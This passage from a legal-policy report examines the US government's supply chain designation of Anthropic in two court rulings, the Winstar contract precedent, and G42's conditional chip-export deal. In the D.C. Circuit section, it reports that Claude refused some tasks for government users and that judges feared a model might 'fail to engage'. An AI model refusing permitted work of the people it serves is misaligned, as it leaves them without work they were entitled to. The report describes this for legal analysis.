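The government also had trouble meeting the terms of section 3252, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin interpreted these words as describing covert attacks, which would not include a company openly announcing its conditions. The law also requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are unavailable and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth stated that none were available but did not discuss any. Department regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it instead. The government called these errors harmless, but Lin disagreed because fuller information might have changed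 Hegseth's mind. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

Finally, Lin found the designation arbitrary, which in administrative law means, among other things, that the official explanation does not fit the evidence. Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday, and Michael finished the memo justifying it the following Monday. Michael's explanation then changed. In a declaration of 17 March he said that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. Officials also kept dealing with Anthropic despite the alleged risk of sabotage. Michael pursued a contract with the company the day after the designation, and in April the White House discussed working with it on Mythos.

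Anthropic did not win every claim. Lin rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She ruled that nine departments and agencies, including the Defense Department, the Treasury and the State Department, had broken the law by cutting off Claude, but she ruled for five others on that claim because the record did not show that their decisions were final. Her orders also left the Defense Department free to choose another vendor and end its contracts by lawful means. Lawfare made the same point in an analysis of the case, writing that the government does not need "extraordinary powers" to stop working with a vendor.

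### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

Federal law sends challenges to section 4713 orders directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the order against Anthropic while it considered the case, No. 26-1049. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. In September the court upheld the order two to one.

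The wording of section 4713 helped the government. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted model training as manipulation because Anthropic used it to stop Claude from performing certain tasks. Anthropic argued that the neighbouring words "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit the law to suppliers with bad motives. The majority replied, in a passage quoted in Anthropic's petition, that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

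Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, also found "ample support" for the claim that Claude posed a risk. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the opinion cited tasks Claude had refused to perform for government users and a dispute over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas operation. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

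That seems to contradict the California record, in which Anthropic could enforce its usage policy only by contract. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Anthropic cannot reach a model after the military has deployed it, though it does decide beforehand what the model learns to refuse. But the evidence that this had endangered the military is weak. The refusals described in the California case occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the commercial version of Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the D.C. Circuit relied on. The department could also test for refusals before it deployed a model, although testing cannot cover every situation in combat. A court that defers to the secretary's judgement may accept a risk of this size, but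 its acceptance does not show that the risk was large.

The majority acknowledged procedural shortcomings but considered them harmless, because hearing Anthropic first "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. This reasoning is hard to defend as a general rule, since an official would owe a company less of a hearing the more firmly he had already made up his mind. In August the same court had taken a stricter line in a case brought by Hesai, which the department had listed as a Chinese military company. The court said it "cannot presume" that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. The majority also dismissed Anthropic's due process claim, because the department had notified the company promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards.

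The majority rejected the First Amendment claim on the facts, finding that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its advocacy on AI policy.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. In her view, Congress passed the 2018 law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

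The statute's text gives the majority some support, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law had said "an adversary". But Henderson's objection to the breadth of the ruling is persuasive. Every software company decides what its product will and won't do, so under the ruling's definition almost all of them manipulate their products. An ordinary supplier's remaining protection is the requirement that the secretary find a real danger to national security and no milder remedy, and the majority accepted Hegseth's findings on both.

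### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different orders under different laws, so neither decision cancels the other.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | The same, plus data extraction and other manipulation |
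| Reason for the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Procedural errors | Not harmless | Harmless |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The courts' findings on motive are the hardest to reconcile, because Hegseth signed both letters and dated them the same day. The findings differ partly because the California case covered a wider range of measures. A refused contract term may explain why the department removed Claude from military systems, but it does not explain why the president also banned it from the National Endowment for the Arts. However, the section 3252 designation applied only to national security systems, and Lin found it retaliatory too, so the courts also disagree about why Hegseth acted.

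In practice, one court win was enough for the government to keep Claude out of defence work. Anthropic's victory in California removes the government-wide ban and the ban on its private dealings with military contractors, but the section 4713 order still lets the department exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises those contractors to treat the order as an active requirement.

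Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is difficult to reconcile with a ruling that redefines supply chain risk for all federal contractors. The petition appears to still be pending. In the California case, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides then agreed to pause that appeal (No. 26-2011) until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

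### What retaliation law can do for a developer

Retaliation law restricts a government's reasons for withdrawing, and a developer can use it even if its contract gives it no protection. In *Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that contractors can challenge a termination that punishes them for speaking on matters of public concern. Relief can also come quickly, as Anthropic obtained its first injunction 17 days after it sued, while a claim for contract damages might have taken years.

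Its main weakness is that it depends on proof of motive. Anthropic had exceptionally good evidence, because the president and the defence secretary attacked its views in the same posts that announced its punishment. If Hegseth had instead sent a short letter saying that the department needed different terms, Anthropic would have had little to sue over, and other officials can learn to do that.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling narrows the protection further. A developer may criticise a contract term in public, but if it also refuses the term, the government can cite the refusal as its reason. Criticism and refusal nearly always occur together in access disputes, so a court has to decide which one motivated the official. In California, Lin asked the government's lawyers about the clearest case, whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment,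 and they declined to answer yes or no.

A successful claim also restores only a company's eligibility. Lin could stop the government from blacklisting Anthropic but could not make the Pentagon want to buy from it again.

### Who lost access

Civilian agencies cut off Claude first, although most of them had no part in the dispute. On 27 February the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, said it would suspend all Anthropic models on its USAi platform, and the federal personnel office blocked Claude. Within about a week the Treasury had removed it and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended it. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders. Lin's injunction of 26 March suspended the directive behind these decisions.

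The measures also hurt Anthropic's business with private customers. One partner replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that if the measures returned in full, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

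The Defense Department's chief information officer had ordered all components on 5 March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about 1 September. The status of the July 2025 agreement is less clear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government told Lin during the summer that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended.

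The NSA is part of the department, so the removal order applied to it too. But the NSA began deploying Mythos in April, according to news reports that Lin cited. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch software flaws, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. A tool for finding flaws does not control weapons, so the department can treat it differently without entirely contradicting itself. But the department was still accepting a model from a company it said it could not trust to leave its models intact.

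After the talks collapsed, the military also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran, according to the same CNBC report. On 20 November Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not doing so for "war activities" or "supply chain activities", which did not rule out other uses.

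## Suing the US government for a broken promise: the Winstar case

Anthropic's retaliation claims depended on the government's motives, not on what its contract promised. A company that wants money for a broken promise needs a contract, and the clearest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). Three firms had taken over failing savings banks because federal regulators promised them favourable accounting treatment. Congress then passed a law that stopped the regulators from keeping the promise, and the Court held that the government owed damages.

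### Accounting in place of cash

American savings banks, or thrifts, made long-term home loans at fixed rates. When interest rates rose in the late 1970s, many had to pay depositors more than their loans earned, and about 435 failed between 1981 and 1983. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC) insured their deposits but could not afford to close every insolvent thrift. In 1985 it had $4.55 billion in reserves, while closing them all would have cost an estimated $15.8 billion. Regulators therefore encouraged healthier thrifts and outside investors to take over the failing ones.

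Regulators had little cash, so they offered lenient accounting instead. Every thrift had to hold a minimum amount of capital to absorb losses. If a failing thrift's debts exceeded its assets, the firm that took it over could record the gap as an asset, called supervisory goodwill, and count it towards the minimum. In 1981 Glendale Federal, which had a net worth of $277 million, took over a thrift whose liabilities exceeded its assets by $734 million. Without the goodwill, the merged bank would have been insolvent by about $460 million on its first day. The government gained too, because closing the failing thrift would have cost it about $1.8 billion upfront, and it could expect to recover only about $1 billion of that.

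The arrangement also produced paper profits. A firm could write off the goodwill over up to 40 years but book the expected gains on the failed thrift's marked-down loans over about seven. With $280 million of each, it would record a $7 million cost and a $40 million gain each year, adding $33 million to its reported annual profit for seven years. For the next 33 years, it would record the $7 million annual cost with no gain to offset it.

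In 1989 Congress required thrifts to hold core capital of at least 3% of their assets and phased out the counting of goodwill toward that capital by 1995. Regulators seized and liquidated the thrifts that two of the firms, Winstar and Statesman, had acquired. Glendale survived by raising a large amount of private capital. Congress had good reasons for the change, because the old accounting had hidden losses and let weak thrifts grow. But the firms had already taken on the failed thrifts' debts and could not hand them back.

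The government argued that its regulators had only described the policy at the time. Glendale's merger agreement did not mention goodwill, but it incorporated resolutions and letters that did. Justice David Souter, who wrote the lead opinion, agreed with the lower courts that these documents were part of a contract. He wrote that it would have been "madness" for the firms to accept such debts with only the protection they had under the government's reading. Another thrift had lost a similar case because its contract expressly let the government change the capital requirements.

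### Unmistakability

The government's main defence was the unmistakability doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts will not read a contract as surrendering a sovereign power, such as the power to tax, unless it does so in unmistakable terms, because one legislature should not lightly bind the next. The thrift agreements never plainly said that Congress would keep the capital rules unchanged.

Souter answered that the firms wanted only compensation, not an exemption from the 1989 law or an order against it. He borrowed an example from Oliver Wendell Holmes, an earlier justice, in which someone makes a binding promise that it will rain tomorrow. That person cannot make it rain but has to pay if it doesn't. Similarly, the regulators could not stop Congress from changing the law, but they could agree that the government would bear the firms' losses if Congress did.

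On this approach, the doctrine applies only if enforcing the promise would block a sovereign power. A company that sues for a refund under a promised tax exemption is in effect asking the court to cancel the tax, so it needs an unmistakable promise even though it seeks only money. A company that sues over a contract to sell food to the army does not need such a promise.

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but thought Souter's distinction artificial, because nearly every contract makes a party liable for failing to perform. He treated the doctrine as a common-sense presumption that governments do not usually promise to limit their own powers, and found that these firms had overcome it. Scalia's criticism is a good one, because in a regulated industry a promise to pay for any change in the rules can be hard to tell apart from a promise not to change them. Souter conceded that such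 promises may deter needed regulation by making it more expensive, but he thought the alternative was worse, because companies would charge more to deal with a government that could escape its debts by passing a law.

### Sovereign acts

Normally a party cannot escape a contract by making its own performance impossible. The sovereign acts doctrine gives the government some relief from this rule, because the government makes laws as well as contracts. In *Horowitz* (1925), a buyer bought silk from the army's Ordnance Department. The government's Railroad Administration then placed an embargo on silk freight, and the price fell before the silk arrived. The buyer got no damages, because the embargo was a "public and general" act and would also have excused a private seller.

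Souter gave two reasons why the 1989 law did not excuse the government. First, he wrote, a law is not public and general if it has the substantial effect of releasing the government from its own contracts. In the congressional debates, both supporters and opponents expected this law to do that. Second, even a general law excuses a party only if both sides had assumed that no such change would happen. But the capital rules had changed three times in 1982 alone, and the government's lawyer agreed at the hearing that tighter standards were exactly what the parties had thought might happen.

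Seven of the nine justices ruled for the firms, but they wrote three opinions, according to a commentary from the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' association.

| Justices | Unmistakability | Sovereign acts |
|---|---|---|
| Souter, Stevens, Breyer | Does not apply to a promise to cover losses | No excuse, because the law relieved the government of its own contracts and the change was foreseeable |
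| O'Connor | Same | No excuse, because the change was foreseeable |
| Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas | Applies, but the promise was clear enough | No excuse for abrogating the essential bargain |
| Rehnquist, with Ginsburg joining most of his dissent | Applies and defeats the claim | The law was public and general |

No single line of reasoning won five votes. A company that wants to rely on *Winstar* should therefore try to satisfy both Souter's and Scalia's opinions, with a contract that describes the promised treatment clearly and states who pays if the law changes.

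### What the firms recovered

The Supreme Court left the amount of damages to the lower courts. Glendale won about $909 million in 1999, but the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these cases, set the award aside. The trial judge had based much of it on the liabilities Glendale had taken over from the government, a measure the appeals judges considered too speculative. Glendale was eventually awarded about $381 million for losses it had suffered by relying on the promise. The Federal Circuit upheld that sum in 2004, 15 years after the law changed.

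Claims for lost profits often failed because the firms could not prove what they would have earned. California Federal, another thrift, recovered no lost profits but received about $23 million for the cost of raising replacement capital. The other firms had to bring their own claims, and the last of these cases ended in December 2015, according to the encyclopedia article *United States v. Winstar Corp*.

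### Officials who promise too much

FSLIC clearly had the authority to make its promises, because a statute let it guarantee firms against losses from taking over failing thrifts. Officials who negotiate with AI developers may lack that power. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Insurance Corp v. Merrill* (1947) shows the danger. A wheat grower told a government insurer's local agent that he was reseeding most of his crop on winter wheat land, and the agent assured him that the insurance would cover it. Unknown to the grower, a published regulation excluded such wheat. When drought destroyed the crop, the insurer refused to pay for the reseeded part, and the Court ruled in its favor. According to a passage in *Merrill* that 178 later decisions have quoted, anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official may not stay "within the bounds of his authority".

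Estoppel, which can prevent a party from going back on a statement that somebody else relied on, seldom helps a company in the grower's position. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a former Navy employee with a disability pension asked how much he could earn without losing it. Navy staff gave him wrong information, orally and in writing, and he lost six months of benefits. The Court refused to restore them because, under the Constitution, only a statute can authorise payments from the Treasury. A court therefore cannot use estoppel to award money that Congress has not approved.

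The decision, usually cited as *OPM v. Richmond*, did not rule that estoppel can never work against the government. But an archived page from the Department of Justice's litigation manual, *209. Estoppel*, notes that the Supreme Court has never applied it against the government. A developer that gave up something valuable because an official assured it of fair treatment would need a very unusual case to win on estoppel.

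### Termination and "other transactions"

A termination for convenience clause may let the government lawfully end a valid contract without paying for the supplier's lost profit. Omitting the clause does not necessarily protect the supplier, because courts read it into many procurement contracts that should have contained it. If such a clause had covered the thrift agreements, the firms might have had no claim for breach.

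A supplier can still win if it proves that the government ended the contract in bad faith or abused its discretion. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the US government, has let contractors of USAID, the foreign aid agency, pursue that argument over a mass termination, according to PubKGroup's *COFC Attempts to “Break the Sisyphean Cycle” of Its Jurisdiction*. The ruling did not decide whether the contractors were right.

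Agencies often buy AI prototypes through other transaction agreements, which are contracts that fall outside most procurement rules. The Defense Department used one for its July 2025 deal with Anthropic. Because the two sides write their own termination terms, a developer with enough bargaining power can ask for a long notice period or for compensation if the government stops early.

This flexibility comes with some doubt about which court can hear a dispute. The Tucker Act lets the Court of Federal Claims hear contract claims for money, but the court's judges disagree about how far their powers extend to other transactions. In a February 2025 case brought by the defence company Raytheon, the court called itself the "de facto forum" for protests over the award of these agreements. Four months later, another of its judges wrote that there was "no present definitive answer" to the question,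 according to Arnold & Porter's *Court of Federal Claims Specifies “Jurisdictional Blackout” During OT Prototype Phase* (2025).

Both cases concerned how the government chose its suppliers, not whether it broke an agreement. The outlook for a breach claim is somewhat better. In August 2025 the same court decided a claim for damages under an "other transaction" agreement much as it would any contract dispute, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), although the contractor, Spectre, lost. The Federal Circuit dismissed the appeal by agreement in December, so the case produced no appellate ruling (*Spectre Corp. v. United States*, 2025). The Court of Federal Claims also treats grants as contracts if they meet the standard conditions, according to Columbia Law School's *Court of Federal Claims* (2025). This suggests that the court cares more about whether both sides took on binding obligations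 than about what a document is called.

### A contract for computing power

Suppose the Energy Department signs a contract to reserve 10,000 chips at a national laboratory for one year for a developer, who agrees to a fee of $40 million. After six months, the department takes the chips back.

The developer must first show that a statute lets the department sell machine time and that the person who signed had the power to bind the department. If so, unmistakability should cause little trouble, because renting out a computer is much closer to buying food for the army than to granting a tax exemption. In his *Winstar* concurrence, Justice Stephen Breyer gave a similar example of the government selling surplus oil. He thought the government should pay if a new environmental law stopped the shipment and a private seller would have had to pay in the same circumstances.

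Whether the sovereign acts defence succeeds depends on why the department withdrew. If it simply wanted the chips for its own research, the defence fails because there was no sovereign act. If Congress had reserved all federal supercomputers for national defence work, the law would mainly affect the government's own contracts, and the defence would fail under Souter's reasoning. An emergency law that cut electricity to every large data centre, public or private, would be more like the silk embargo. The department would then probably have an excuse, unless the contract made it responsible for that risk.

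Standard termination for convenience clauses cover government purchases. Here the government is the seller, so the department could stop early only if the contract allowed it. If an agency had instead reserved capacity in the developer's data centre, that would be a purchase, which the agency could normally end for convenience.

If the developer wins and can find other chips, its damages are easy to calculate. If the remaining six months cost it $28 million elsewhere instead of $20 million under the contract, its basic damages are $8 million, plus a refund of anything it had prepaid for those months.

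### A promise about test results

Suppose a government testing body such as CAISI signs a memorandum promising not to use a model's test results against its developer. The tests reveal a dangerous hacking ability, and another department uses the results to justify restricting exports of the model.

If the memorandum says it is not legally binding, the developer has no contract claim. Even if it is binding, the head of a testing body can probably make promises about how the body's own staff act, but not about another department's export powers. Under *Merrill*, the developer bears the risk of misjudging what the official has authority to promise.

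Unmistakability is a bigger obstacle here than in the computing contract, because enforcing the promise literally would stop the government from acting on a danger it had discovered. The developer could follow Souter and ask only for money, but "we will not use the results" sounds like a limit on the government's power rather than an offer to insure the developer. A judge who followed Scalia would also be hard to persuade that the government, by using such a general phrase, had meant to give up export controls.

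There may also be powers that no government can give up by contract. In the 19th century Mississippi granted a company a charter to run lotteries and outlawed lotteries a year later. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, because a state cannot bargain away its power to protect the public. Souter left open whether the same rule binds the federal government, since the thrift firms were asking only for compensation.

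The sovereign acts doctrine is a weaker defense for the government if it restricts only the developer's model, because an order against one company is hard to describe as general. A rule covering every model with the same hacking ability would probably qualify. Estoppel adds almost nothing to the developer's claim, even though the developer handed over its model because it trusted the promise. Termination for convenience also matters little. Using a right to leave the memorandum would end future testing but would not by itself release the testers from a duty to keep earlier results confidential.

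The lack of a price is a further difficulty. In *Higbie* (2015), a government employee sued over a broken promise of confidentiality in a mediation agreement. The Federal Circuit held that the Court of Federal Claims could not hear the case, because nothing in the agreement suggested that the parties expected a breach to lead to payment. The memorandum could avoid this by setting a sum that the government must pay if it misuses the results. But the testing body would need legal authority to promise that money, and few officials would want to defend paying a company whose model had proved dangerous.

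### Money instead of access

A developer that wins a contract case usually gets money rather than its chips or its government customer. The Court of Federal Claims has no general power to issue injunctions, as Dorsey & Whitney (2025) explain. Federal district courts can order agencies to act, but they may have to turn away a case that is really about a contract. In April 2025 the Supreme Court indicated that certain claims over terminated grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, according to Jenner & Block's *Grant Terminations and Court of Federal Claims Litigation*. That decision was brief and preliminary, and the boundary between the courts' jurisdictions is still in dispute. Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026) describes an Illinois federal court that kept a challenge to grant terminations.

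Damages are a fair substitute for something the developer can buy elsewhere, such as ordinary computing time. They work badly if the government controlled the only supply, or if the developer's main loss was a head start. To recover lost profits on a model it never trained, a developer would have to prove what the model would have earned. Thrifts failed at an easier version of this task, even with years of accounts to draw on.

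Suing is also slow. Under many contracts, a company must first take its claim to the agency's own contracting officer, and it generally has a year to challenge the officer's decision in the Court of Federal Claims. The thrifts waited seven years for the Supreme Court to settle liability alone, and regulators had liquidated two of them long before then. The prospect of paying may not deter an agency much either, since a standing government fund pays many judgments, although agencies must repay it after ordinary procurement disputes.

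English public law comes closer to protecting access itself, through the doctrine of legitimate expectation. If a public body makes a clear promise without relevant qualification, a court can stop it from breaking that promise unless the public interest justifies the change. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority decided to close a home that it had promised severely disabled residents for life. The Court of Appeal ruled the closure unlawful, even though the residents had no contract. Courts usually set the decision aside rather than award damages, which were the remedy in *Winstar*. A developer could try this argument if a British ministry broke a clear promise to keep its test results confidential. It would be much less likely to succeed in enforcing a memorandum that describes itself as voluntary, or in holding ministers to a promise of light regulation, because judges give governments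 wide latitude on national policy and cannot overrule an Act of Parliament. AISI could not use the doctrine against a private developer that stopped sharing its models.

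## Compute promised in return for concessions: the United Arab Emirates and Britain

The thrifts in *Winstar* had contracts, and some eventually collected damages. The Emirati company G42 gave up its Chinese equipment and investments in the hope of buying American chips, without any known contract with the US government. It eventually got chips, but its current permission expires in April 2027. Britain backed Stargate UK, a data centre project whose published terms did not oblige OpenAI to buy anything. It also signed a non-binding technology agreement with the United States. OpenAI paused the project and the United States suspended the agreement, and Britain had no legal claim in either case.

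### What G42 gave up before it had chips

In late 2023, besides phasing out Huawei's hardware, G42 announced that it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms and selling its investments in China. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* attributes this to American fears that China could gain access to advanced US technology through the company. In 2024, G42 also gave up a stake in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, according to *UAE’s Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape.

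G42's first reward came from Microsoft, which announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board, as Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) reports. The investment came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is between the two companies. Microsoft (2024) calls the agreement "binding" and says that it gives the American and Emirati governments assurances on security and responsible use, and that the companies developed it in close consultation with both. Microsoft's description contains no American promise to license chips, so G42 apparently took on binding duties without any commitment from the government whose permission it needed.

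The US approval of December 2024 covered a Microsoft-run site. A larger exchange followed in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership framework. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build a campus with 5 gigawatts of data centres, the largest such project outside the United States, and American companies would help operate it. The first part, Stargate UAE, was a 1-gigawatt centre involving OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) gave a target of 200 megawatts for 2026.

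The number of chips the United States would allow is less certain. Malay Mail (2025) reports that two anonymous sources described a preliminary agreement for 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, starting in 2025 and possibly lasting until 2030, with 100,000 a year going to G42. G42 could hardly have held American officials to that number, because it came from unnamed people describing a draft.

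The White House was more exact about what the Emirates owed. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reports that they had to invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the Emirates, and bring their national security rules closer to American ones. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* instead describes $1.4 trillion of Emirati investment over ten years, with each side matching the other dollar for dollar. The Emirates could meet one measure and miss the other, because a gigawatt of data centre capacity may not cost the same in Texas as in Abu Dhabi. American officials who wanted to slow the chip licences could cite whichever measure the Emirates were behind on.

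The first licences under the framework excluded G42. They covered tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Tom's Hardware, but only for American companies with data centres in the Emirates. In November 2025 the United States approved the export of thousands more chips, provided that the Emirates gave security assurances and set up a controlled environment for the technology, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, later confirmed that the company had its licences. He said they came with conditions, and that G42 already had safeguards against diverting the chips or using them remotely without permission (Ildenaro.it's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*). The first batch arrived by 8 May 2026, about 29 months after Xiao had promised to phase out Huawei.

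### Licensed and delivered by late 2026

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department replaced much of this case-by-case licensing with a standing exemption. Under *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), suppliers can ship advanced chips without a licence to Emirati government agencies, to G42 and its cloud business Core42, and to eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Any other company in the Emirates still needs a licence, though the department intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment firm that G42 co-founded.

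The department's stated reasons included the Emirates' trade with the United States, their investments there and their "key role" in the war against Iran (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The Emirates had been asking for easier access since the Biden administration. According to Hindustan Times, they asked the White House again after the war began, citing the better trade treatment India received after becoming a major defence partner in 2016, and officials were more receptive.

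The same article mentions a possible influence outside the official bargain. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati national security adviser who controls G42, agreed with others to invest $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. The White House denies any conflict of interest. If the investment did help G42, it is still poor security, because it may be worthless or even a handicap under the next president.

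These reports don't show how many chips have arrived. The ambassador gave no number in his reported May remarks, and the "thousands" approved in November are far below the 100,000 a year in the 2025 draft. Construction is also behind the original plan. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* reports that the first 200 megawatts were nearly finished and that work had continued through the war, even though Iranian drones had hit Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September the Emirates were replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. In late October, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) still described the campus as planned. It is unclear whether the first 200 megawatts were running by then. Some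 of the delay since May therefore has causes that a promise from Washington could not have removed.

### How an export licence works as leverage

An export licence permits a sale but does not commit the government to permit the next one. The exporter usually applies, so Nvidia deals with the Commerce Department while the foreign buyer waits. Officials can put pressure on that buyer by delaying a licence, without refusing it. Before July, licences for the Emirates could take months and were often late, according to Hindustan Times. Under the general export regulations, the department can also suspend or revoke an existing licence without notice.

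The July exemption spares G42 the wait, but it is not much more secure. The Export Control Reform Act allowed the department to issue the rule without asking for public comment, and the department can amend the list of approved companies in the same way. Approved companies also remain subject to part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts particular users and uses. It contains the provision on foreign military intelligence that the department invoked against Anthropic in June. The department could stop sales to G42 by sending Nvidia a letter under part 744, even while G42 was still on the approved list. G42 would also need a licence to transfer chips it had already received to an unapproved company inside the Emirates.

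G42 and Core42 also face a deadline that the eight American companies do not, because their approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027 "absent subsequent notice" from the department. Delay therefore works against the two companies. Officials can let the approval expire by doing nothing, whereas to revoke a licence they would have to act and answer to an ally for it.

The rule's explanatory text adds that the two companies will have to reapply if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control specialists had never seen such a condition and could not tell how G42 might satisfy it. Registering in an American state might be enough, or Washington might expect Americans to own a majority of the shares, or to control only the most sensitive parts of the business.

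The legal text creates a further problem for G42. The explanatory section implies that the company would not have to reapply if it became American, but under the operative note the approval expires unless the department gives notice, with no exception for a company that has changed its nationality. On a literal reading, G42 could sell itself to American investors in March 2027 and still lose the approval if the department did not give notice by April. Officials would probably give notice, but G42 would have made an almost irreversible concession without a guarantee that they would.

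If the approval lapses, G42 can apply for a new one. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The rule sets no penalty for a late decision and no specific criteria for approving a company to receive chips. Companies can appeal many export decisions to a senior official in the Commerce Department, but they cannot appeal the making or amending of a regulation, and the approved list is part of a regulation. The limits on judicial review that made a lawsuit unattractive to Anthropic in June also apply here. In practice, therefore, any challenge has to come from the Emirati government, through diplomacy.

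### What approval in instalments protects

Approving chips in stages limits what the United States can lose, because it could stop the remaining batches if G42 let chips reach China. Each stage also lets the United States set conditions and check whether the buyer meets them, as it did before the first delivery. Staging works particularly well with AI chips because Nvidia keeps releasing faster ones. G42 can keep the chips it has, but it will fall behind its competitors if it cannot buy the next generation.

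The Emirates get similar protection insofar as they also pay in stages. The $1.4 trillion pledge runs over ten years, so they can slow their investments if the chips stop coming. Strict matching would help both sides, because neither would give much more than it had received. However, G42 made its first concessions before the matching started, and no later schedule provides anything in return for them. The Emirates also cannot take back their military support against Iran.

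Their other protection is what the United States would lose in a quarrel. EnterpriseAM notes that Microsoft and Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, own shares in G42 and have influence in Washington. The Emirates have invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and they host American military bases that have become more important since the war began. These interests give the administration a reason to renew the approval, but they don't entitle G42 to it.

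The data centres of American companies in the Emirates are also a hostage in Williamson's sense, but a weak one, because Washington could cut off G42's chip imports without cutting off Microsoft's. The July rule lets those American companies keep importing chips after G42's approval expires. Microsoft could not easily import chips for G42, because the exemption requires every end user to be on the approved list.

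The Emirates have also weakened their bargaining position by reassuring the Americans. When the first chips arrived, the ambassador said, "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away," according to Khaleej Times. American officials who worry about China want to hear this, but they also learn from it that the Emirates do not plan to turn to another supplier if the terms get worse.

### The condition that G42 become American

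The April deadline gives more reason to suspect hold-up in G42's case. EnterpriseAM offers three explanations for the clause: Washington may want a way out if technology leaks to China, something to trade for other Emirati promises such as the investment pledge, or a stake in G42 like the one it took in the chipmaker Intel.

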